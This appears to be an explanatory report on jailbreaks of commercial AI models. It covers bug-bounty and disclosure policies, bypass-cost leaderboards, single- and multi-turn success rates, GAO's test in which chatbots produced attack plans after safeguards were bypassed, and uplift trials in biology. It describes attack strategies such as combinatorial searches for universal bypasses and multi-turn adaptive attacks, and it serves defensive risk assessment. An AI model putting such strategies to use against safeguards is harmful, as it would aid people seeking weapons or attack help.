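Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Researchers can sometimes earn money from an outside contest instead. The security company Gray Swan relaunched one in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for bypassing leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

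The paid programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic require more than a single embarrassing screenshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the predecessor of its current one, required researchers to find a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed on all five could earn the full $25,000. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions and pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are.

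In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. Google (2023) had earlier excluded harmful answers that were already available online. Microsoft asks a similar question about content on weapons. Companies on both sides of the dispute thus care about what an answer adds to what people can already get, but they disagree about whether a bypass that adds a lot belongs in a reward programme.

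Judging by its bounties, OpenAI seems to take a universal biology bypass about as seriously as a major software flaw. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses. The $50,000 reward for the biology bypass falls between the two base rewards. The comparison is rough, because a reward also reflects how hard something is to find and how many reports the company expects.

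Google, quoted by SecurityWeek, says a vulnerability reward programme is the wrong format for content issues. It has also argued that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a company may be able to block a known technique quickly without having a general fix. But if quick fixes are possible, the lack of a general one is a poor reason to refuse reports.

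### What researchers say is broken

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain mainly that many companies have no proper way to report a bypass, that those that do usually require broad secrecy, and that each company grades the reports itself. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. When the two tried Google's feedback buttons, they could describe particular answers but not a technique, and they found no way to track what happened to a report.

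They also write that a researcher outside a bounty programme has nowhere to safely report a biology bypass directly to developers. That is too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal bypasses that reveal information about biological threats. The form does not cover narrower bypasses or other subjects.

The secrecy terms are as strict as the two describe. Anthropic forbids bounty participants to disclose any bypass outside the programme without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. A participant who finds a biology bypass that also works on a competitor's model therefore appears to need Anthropic's permission to warn that competitor. Yet in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its websites and other information systems, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each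 organisation.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working bypass before it is fixed would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, and would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. But they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and let them tell governments and other affected companies. Anthropic's programme for cyber bypasses already works much like this. It requires no non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the US government suspended Fable 5, rather than to a difference in the severity of the risk.

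The complaint about grading is harder to assess from outside. A company has a motive to understate the severity of a bypass, because admitting a serious one damages its reputation, and Anthropic confirms that it grades using an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that any company has graded unfairly. The critics have interests too. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, and Barton-Cooper has found and reported universal bypasses himself. Publishing the rubric and allowing appeals to an independent expert, as they propose, would let others check the grading.

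In March 2025, Longpre and Appel made a similar diagnosis in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which summarises a paper with 34 authors. They found that many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Part of the reason is that a company's terms of service may prohibit the testing that reveals a flaw, so Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. They also want reward programmes to cover safety flaws as well as security ones.

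Their standard report form would include how often the unwanted output appears. This is useful for bypasses because a model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. A screenshot shows only that a failure is possible. A company needs the rate to judge how much effort an attack would take, and later to check whether its fix worked.

Both pairs of authors propose a central body to receive each report once and pass it to every affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also have it grade reports, set deadlines for fixes, pay researchers with money from the companies, and publish how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a small step in this direction by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process. The 2025 note shows the limit of this approach, since CERT/CC reached the vendors but could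 not make them respond.

The pharmacy chain can avoid some of these problems by giving researchers one address for reporting both leaks and bypasses, and by promising not to sue those who test in good faith. If a bypass defeats only an instruction in the chain's own system prompt, the chain can fix it. If it defeats the provider's filters, the chain should forward the report to the provider. The chain should therefore ask whether the provider accepts such reports before signing the contract.

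## How often do filters fail, and what does it cost to get past them?

Testers usually measure the strength of a content filter in one of two ways. One is the success rate, which is the share of attempts that get an answer the filter should have blocked. The other is the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a universal bypass, one that works across a whole subject. Success rates are easier to collect, but they give little indication of whether an attacker can reuse what worked.

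The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a tester tries the same 1,000 techniques on two models. On model A, every technique works on 2% of harmful requests. On model B, 995 techniques never work and five work on 80% of requests. The techniques' average success rate is lower on B, 0.4% against 2%. But someone who tries them at random will find a universal bypass for B after about 200 techniques, while none of the 1,000 is a universal bypass for A.

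The difference matters most to an attacker who needs many answers. Getting 20 answers would take about 1,000 attempts on model A and, once the attacker has a technique that works, about 25 on model B.

### What FAR.AI's search cost

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the cost of bypasses for leading models. The team collected 67 building blocks for bypasses, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. They sent the attacks as chat messages and scored the text replies, so the results apply fairly directly to text-only models.

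The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in stages:

1. Every attack faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half of them.
2. Attacks that passed in a domain faced 24 new requests there, again with a pass mark of half.
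3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal.

| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 assembled by hand | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

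Each average is the team's total spending divided by the number of bypasses it found, which implies that the team spent roughly $3,700 on the random search for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages cover only the providers' charges for processing text. An attacker would also need FAR.AI's toolkit, or the time to build one.

Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one bypass, tests each candidate on eight requests, and uses about a hundred requests only on promising candidates. For this attacker, a universal bypass of Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in each of the four domains other than biology. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, probably because it uses the simple average. The post also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, but in the paper, the random search found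 no universal bypass in biology for any of the four models.

The $14,000 figure is an estimate based on what the search could have missed, not the price of breaking Claude Fable 5. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. The team therefore assumed that it might have missed about three working attacks and calculated the cost of finding one. Both models get the same figure, so it doesn't indicate which is stronger.

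The search also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more to run but can succeed where fixed attacks fail. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that experts had broken every system tested. His *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the time needed for a universal bypass had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours on some models within six months. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later, so his result doesn't show that experts can break them, but it suggests that a skilled team might succeed where FAR.AI's random search failed.

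FAR.AI used its attacks to define a "Minimal Standard" for safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly, such as input and output filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Failing the standard is good evidence that a developer has neglected available protections, though FAR.AI acknowledges that passing it is much weaker evidence of security.

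The July ranking has some outside support, but it is already out of date. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom in August, but the newer Grok 4.7 High ranks third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. A developer's filters can improve a lot between versions, so a customer choosing a model now should look for results on that exact model.

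### Success rates for one message and for a conversation

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt gets past a newer model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, its estimates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Gemini 4 Neon, they were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are low for attacks designed to succeed, but an attacker can usually try more than once.

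An "attempt" can be a single message or a whole conversation, and the choice can change how models rank. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single messages. They also ran nearly 7,000 attacks in total in which the attacker could adjust later messages based on the model's earlier answers.

| Model | Success with one message | Success over several turns |
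|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did far worse than GPT-5.4 against single-message attacks but far better against attacks spread over a conversation. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would choose the wrong model for a chatbot that holds long conversations. Model settings matter too, since turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved its failure rate over several turns.

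These are older models, and Cisco tested them without the system prompts and extra filters that a finished product might have. Its tests also covered much milder content than Gray Swan's, including profanity. This range of content affects how to interpret a claim that spread in July. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gave success rates of up to 88%. That number appears to be the Grok result from the May report, which covered many subjects, rather than a success rate for biological weapons.

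### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse, p is 0.014, so the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. The table applies the same formula to three of Gray Swan's chemical results.

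| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 7% | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 11% | 69% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 25% | 95% | Over 99% |

Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are a rough guide at best. A 1.4% average could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance of getting through on each attempt. It could also mean that 1.4% of requests always get through and the rest never do, in which case repeating a blocked request would not help. Most models probably fall between these extremes.

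Repeating a request without any bypass seems to help very little. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests ten times this way. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15.

Skill matters much more than repetition. In one set of contest results from Gray Swan, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, nearly everyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. Many of the others may have given up early, but the results also suggest that people who find something that works keep using it.

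The chance of success, p, also changes as both sides learn. An attacker can raise it by using a refusal to improve the next attempt, and the provider can lower it. According to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk, and it retests the model against bypasses found earlier. The fiftieth attempt from a flagged account may therefore have a much smaller chance of succeeding than the first.

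Account bans limit the number of attempts an attacker can make per account. If the provider bans an account after five attempts, an attacker facing GPT-6.2 Astra has about a 7% chance of success with each account. The attacker would need about 15 accounts on average to succeed, assuming attempts are independent. Each account may need a new phone number or payment card, so a low success rate makes the attack more expensive. Bans work only if the provider notices the failed attempts and can recognise the same person behind a new account.

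Bans and stricter filters also affect people with good reasons to ask. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A provider that bans people quickly needs an appeal process for cases like this.

People can run a model with downloadable weights without an account that the developer could ban. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that the developer also can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Once someone shares a working bypass, others can use it on those copies indefinitely.

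The pharmacy's chatbot is harder to protect this way than ChatGPT, because its customers don't log in. All their messages reach the provider through the chain's single account, so if the provider suspends that account for abuse, every customer loses the chatbot. The chain should limit the number of messages from each browser or network address, and give the provider an anonymous label for each session so that it can block individual visitors.

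### What counts as a success

A high success rate does not show that the answers were correct or would help an attacker. In FAR.AI's tests, automated graders checked whether an answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the expected harmful content, but not whether it was accurate. A detailed procedure that would fail in a laboratory could therefore count as a success.

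Grading errors matter most when success is rare. FAR.AI compared its graders with human labels on 600 responses. The graders missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Because of the misses, FAR.AI probably undercounted universal bypasses. The false successes hardly affect its main result, because an attack had to succeed on 75% of requests to count. But graders with the same error rate would record a 2.3% attack success rate for a model that blocked every attack, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on chemical misuse. Gray Swan may grade more accurately, but a difference of a point or two between two strong models means little unless the error rate is known.

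### Designing for some failures

An operator should assume that some bypasses will succeed. It then needs to know how much effort they take to find, how many kinds of request they unblock, and whether anyone would notice the search for them, none of which a single success rate measures well.

The difficulty of bypassing a filter matters partly because attackers can choose between models. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so the industry's security depends heavily on the least protected of its capable models. A developer that strengthens its own filters may send an attacker to a competitor. Stronger filters are still worth building, especially if the model is more capable than those that are easier to bypass, but they reduce the total risk by less than one would infer from the developer's own figures.

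A company's response to a reported bypass should depend on how many restricted requests the bypass works on. If it gets the pharmacy's chatbot to give only one forbidden answer about doses, changing the chatbot's instructions may be enough, but if it works on most forbidden questions, fixing one answer achieves almost nothing. Testing the bypass on 20 or 30 other restricted requests would take little effort and help the company tell which case it faces.

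Detection may be the most promising of the three, because searching for a bypass usually means sending many harmful requests. About one in 16 of FAR.AI's random attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and the first stage alone sent 40 harmful requests per attack. An attacker copying that search would send about 640 harmful requests before expecting to find a universal attack. A provider that reviews clusters of refused requests has a good chance of noticing the search, even if its filter eventually fails. It is much less likely to notice someone who already has a working bypass, perhaps copied from a forum, and needs only a few messages.

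The pharmacy chain can test its chatbot on this basis. It should use the same model, settings and system prompt that customers will get, include conversations of several turns, and repeat each request because answers vary. Along with the success rate, it should record how many messages each success took and whether any triggered an alert. If a tester gets through after 200 messages and nobody at the chain notices, improving the alerts is probably a better use of money than trying to lower the success rate further.

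## What does a bypass give someone that they could not get elsewhere?

Getting past a filter helps an attacker only if it provides uplift, which is the difference between two probabilities:

Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

The uplift from a bypass is how much it changes the probability that a particular person completes a particular harmful task, compared with their chance without it. If that person has a 5% chance with a search engine and an 8% chance with the bypassed model, the uplift is 3 percentage points. Uplift can be negative, because a confident wrong answer may waste weeks of someone's time.

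Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which can give a very different impression from the increase in percentage points. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples it, while raising it from 50% to 50.3% multiplies it by only about 1.006. Both changes add 0.3 percentage points, or about three more successes if 1,000 people try. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the starting probability.

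### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that only the added risk counts, a view known as the marginal risk argument. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites them in noting that it is often unclear whether someone could have achieved the same harm by other means, such as an internet search. A model can write something alarming without adding to the danger if a library already holds the same text. But by the same argument, anyone who dismisses an answer because it is "already online" has to show that the person asking would have found it, understood it and told it apart from the wrong answers around it.

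The alternative chosen for comparison can determine how much a bypass appears to help. The figures below are invented and assume a person with no training who has a 12% chance of success with a bypassed model.

| Alternative | Chance of success with it | Uplift from the bypassed model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 4% | 8 points |
| Search engine and a textbook | 6% | 6 points |
| Open-weight model with its refusals removed | 11% | 1 point |
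| A friend who is an expert | 40% | None (−28 points) |

The formula uses the best alternative the person actually has. The last row applies to few people, since most don't have an expert friend who would help with a crime and keep quiet about it. For most people, the best alternative is realistically a search engine or an open-weight model, and the bypass looks eight times as valuable compared with a search engine as it does compared with an open-weight model.

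How much a bypass helps depends as much on the person as on the alternatives available to them. A specialist already has a high chance of succeeding and may gain little from a chatbot. Someone with no idea how to begin may also gain little, because they can't use a correct answer. Uplift is probably largest for people in between, who can follow instructions but couldn't have written them.

Using other models as the baseline can also hide the risk that the models create together. Suppose four companies' chatbots all give the same dangerous answer after a bypass, and no other source does. Each company can correctly report that its own chatbot adds nothing, since the other three are available, even though removing all four would leave the attacker with no source for the answer. A company deciding whether to strengthen its own filter can reasonably compare its model with competitors' models,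 but a government deciding how to regulate the industry should compare the current situation with one where none of these models would answer.

An analyst needs another baseline, the same model with its filters working, to separate the value of the bypass from the value of the model as a whole. If the filtered model would have answered most of the useful questions anyway, the bypass adds only the answers to the rest.

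Sometimes a bypass adds anonymity but no new information. Someone who gets past the instructions on the pharmacy's chatbot could ask it questions unrelated to medicines without logging in. They would get much the same answers from the provider's own app, but it requires an account that the provider could suspend. If "success" includes not getting caught, this anonymity is also uplift.

### The GAO's four attack plans

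In spring 2026, GAO, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. It assigned each chatbot at random to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each one once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO released the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Senator Maggie Hassan had requested.

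Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got round these safeguards with common bypass techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved a vehicle bomb, one a drone attack on the grid and one a firearms attack on the grid. All four included a suggested location, and three included a suggested time.

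GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. According to GAO's Kevin Walsh, quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

Walsh also described discussing GAO's more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. The company said that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third a redirection towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators still got the information they wanted. The company's tally shows how the safeguards performed on average, but GAO needed only enough useful answers to assemble a plan.

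Four successes in four runs is fairly strong evidence about the group. If each run had less than a 47% chance of succeeding, all four would succeed less than 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The evidence about any single platform is much weaker, because one success is compatible with a wide range of success rates. The results also don't support ranking the platforms, because a platform given the bombing scenario faced a different task from one given the grid. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models.

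A text-only model could not produce some of what GAO obtained. One chatbot generated an image showing where to place the explosive, and another produced a simulated video of a drone attack, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). The bombing plans also named dates around scheduled public events. A model without web access could know about an event only if its training data or the user's message mentioned it.

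GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but argues that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours, when this would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The companies' main objection is that the test had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. This is a sound objection to GAO's comparison, because GAO measured the hours but could only estimate the weeks or months without a control group. The size of the uplift is therefore unknown, and it could still be large.

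Raw Story reports that GAO tested Grok through a paid US account, which Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, regards as lower risk and moderates differently. That would matter if attackers couldn't get such accounts, but anyone with a payment card and a US address probably can. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. That may be true, but only repeating the test would show whether the improvements are enough.

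Adding a control group would not be difficult. GAO could recruit people with similar backgrounds, give them all the same objective and the same 12 hours, and randomly assign them to a search engine alone or a search engine plus a chatbot. Experts would grade the plans without knowing which tools each person had used. If 20% of the search group and 50% of the chatbot group produced a viable plan, a study with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group with an open-weight model would show how much the commercial chatbots add beyond models that people can download.

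Even that trial would measure only planning. Nobody carried out GAO's plans, so the experts' approval means only that they were sound on paper. A beginner who followed one might still fail to obtain the materials, assemble them incorrectly or attract police attention.

Analysts at the non-profit Center for Internet Security had reached a similar result some months earlier. Between August and December 2025, they tried a bypass on three popular AI platforms, on topics that included explosive devices and critical infrastructure. All three platforms gave detailed information on every topic. Their report, *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), concludes that people could probably have found this information through ordinary open-source research.

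The Center and GAO largely agree. Both found that filters could be bypassed and that the facts were mostly public already, and both still think that easier access to specific information changes the threat. They also share a weakness. The word "probably" in the Center's conclusion reflects its analysts' judgement, and neither organisation reported a search by people without AI, so neither can say how long such a search takes or how many people give up.

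### Trials with a control group

Two studies published in February 2026 did compare novices with and without a model, both in biology. They reached apparently opposite results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could search the web and watch videos, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

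The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with models, four succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift by the formula above is −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +6 points by a standard approximation. The result is therefore compatible with models having no effect, modestly reducing the user's chances of success, or nearly doubling them.

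The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks proved so hard. The researchers had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish. With as few successes as they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore looked at partial progress as well:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059, on a one-sided test). The model group also got there about six days sooner.
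- The model group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to a language model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Still, the results consistently suggest that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a very large one is unlikely for those models and users. They warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

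The participants' accounts help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than a written description. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

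*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology work that can be done at a computer. They answered difficult questions or wrote code for biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The control group could search the web but not use AI. The other group could use several models with their ordinary safeguards in place, including one that could search the web and write research reports.

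Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares ratios of successes to failures. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts who could search the web scored 22.2%.

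| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Task | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours |
| Assignment | Random | Partly random |
| Control group's tools | Web search and videos, no AI | Web search, no AI |
| Safeguards on the models | Safety classifiers off | On |
| Success without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | Just over 17% |
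| Uplift | −1.4 points | About 12 points |

The difference between the tasks probably explains most of the gap. A quiz question requires only a correct answer, while someone in a laboratory still has to put that answer into practice. Text-only models are much better suited to the quiz, so an analyst should be careful about treating a high score on biology questions as evidence that a model would help someone make something.

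Zhang and colleagues' design also leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Ten participants alternated between conditions in a fixed order, and the others worked in only one. Everyone knew whether they had a model, and the set of models changed during the study. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to account for a threefold rise in accuracy.

Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. The researchers conclude that current safeguards barely reduce misuse of this kind. But a participant may have had no difficulty because the questions never triggered a filter. The figure shows that the safeguards seldom hindered participants, but it doesn't show that participants bypassed them.

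Neither study measures what a bypass adds. Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off for everyone who had a model, and Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on. Comparing the two studies doesn't measure it either, because their tasks and participants differed. A trial that did would need to give one group the filtered model and another the same model unfiltered. It would probably also need several hundred people if the tasks were as hard as those in the laboratory trial.

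Both studies used models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Anthropic ran earlier trials with novices when it assessed Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and Zhang and colleagues report that these showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as very small, with around 8 to 10 participants, so a few unusually able people could have changed the outcome.

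### Is a bypassed answer as good as a normal one?

A bypass can make the answer it unlocks worse. The model has to deal with whatever the attacker wrapped around the question as well as the question itself, and it may return something fluent but wrong. A bypass that gets past the refusal but delivers little of use is called an "empty jailbreak". Many published bypasses worked less well than their inventors had reported. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that common scoring methods greatly overstated the success of bypasses compared with human judges, partly because bypasses tended to make the models less capable.

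Measuring the loss is hard because few people are qualified to grade instructions for a weapon, and researchers often have no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They took models that could do school mathematics, made them refuse to do it, bypassed the refusal and checked the answers. In another version, they reworded sums to be about bombs to trigger the model's existing filters.

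They called the loss the jailbreak tax:

Tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) ÷ normal accuracy

The calculation counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't make the tax look larger. If a model normally gets 90% of the sums right and 72% after a bypass, the tax is 20%. The researchers tested eight kinds of bypass. Some barely reduced accuracy, but the worst removed up to 92% of the accuracy on mathematics, which would take the model in this example from 90% to about 7%. Bypasses with similar success rates could have very different taxes.

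An operator could once take some comfort from this, but that is much harder now. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biological questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. The strongest automated attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and making that attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse.

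Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested its models, so they had little incentive to exaggerate the problem. They recommend that companies no longer assume a bypass will make a model's answers worse when arguing that the model is safe. That seems right for the strongest models, though the study covers only one company's models.

There are two reasons not to treat the remaining loss as zero. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, so an attacker who hasn't tuned the bypass would probably do worse. The loss was also greater on questions that required reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the most demanding set of questions and 12.0% on the set that relied most on recall.

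Small losses can also add up over a long procedure. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model normally gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then gets all ten steps right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A 7.7% tax lowers the chance of getting each step right to about 88%, and the chance of getting all ten right to about 27%. With a 2% tax, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 49%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the user never catches one. Someone who can check the steps, or who needs the bypass for only one or two of them, would lose much less.

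When a bypass makes a model's answers worse, the errors protect best against beginners, who would otherwise gain most from the model but can't tell which step is wrong. Someone with enough training can spot a mistake and ask again, so the errors offer little protection against them.

### When every fact is already public

Critics of the marginal risk argument usually reply that an attacker needs more than facts. The attacker also has to pick the relevant ones from thousands of pages, put them in order, work out why an attempt failed and keep going. A chatbot can help with all of this, and it will answer the fortieth basic question as readily as the first. On this view, GAO's concession that its information was not new is weak evidence that a bypass gives an attacker nothing extra.

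The trials partly support this reply. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory, participants got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a well-documented skill, and those with models learned it faster. Zhang and colleagues found that access to models was associated with a 37-percentage-point increase in the correction of major errors, though the confidence interval ran from about 6 to 67. Participants seldom rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, so they may have got more from troubleshooting than they realised.

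In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a long virology task, the advantage of having a model disappeared when the researchers gave every novice the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53%, and people without them scored 58%. The researchers suspect that the hard part was finding the paper. If so, the models had mostly been helping people find the right source, and helped much less with understanding it. The result is shaky, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model adds value at every stage.

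There is less evidence about patience. In the laboratory trial, 13 people with models and 12 without dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the two groups reported similar levels of frustration. But paid volunteers with a fixed timetable are a poor stand-in for someone working alone on a crime, so the trial hardly rules out an effect on patience.

Much of the disagreement comes from leaving time out of the definition. A more useful version of the formula sets a deadline:

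Uplift by time t = P(success by t with the model) − P(success by t with the best alternative)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan within a day using a bypassed model, and a 2% chance using a search engine. After six months of effort, the chances are 60% with the model and 58% with the search engine. The uplift is 48 percentage points at one day and 2 at six months, so GAO and the companies could both be right about the same person.

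The right deadline depends on the attacker. A patient, well-funded group can wait, so saving it a few months may make little difference. Someone who is acting in a crisis or is easily discouraged may never finish the slower route. A longer search also gives the person more time to change their mind, or someone else more time to notice.

Lower costs can also increase harm. In December 2025, GAO cited an academic study reporting that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) by more than 95%. If a message used to cost $1 to write and send and now costs 5 cents, a fraudster with $1,000 can send 20,000 messages instead of 1,000. If 1% of recipients fall for either kind, victims rise from 10 to 200, although the uplift for each message is zero. An analyst who defines the task as "deceive 100 people for $1,000" will capture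 this increase, which a definition of "deceive one person" would miss.

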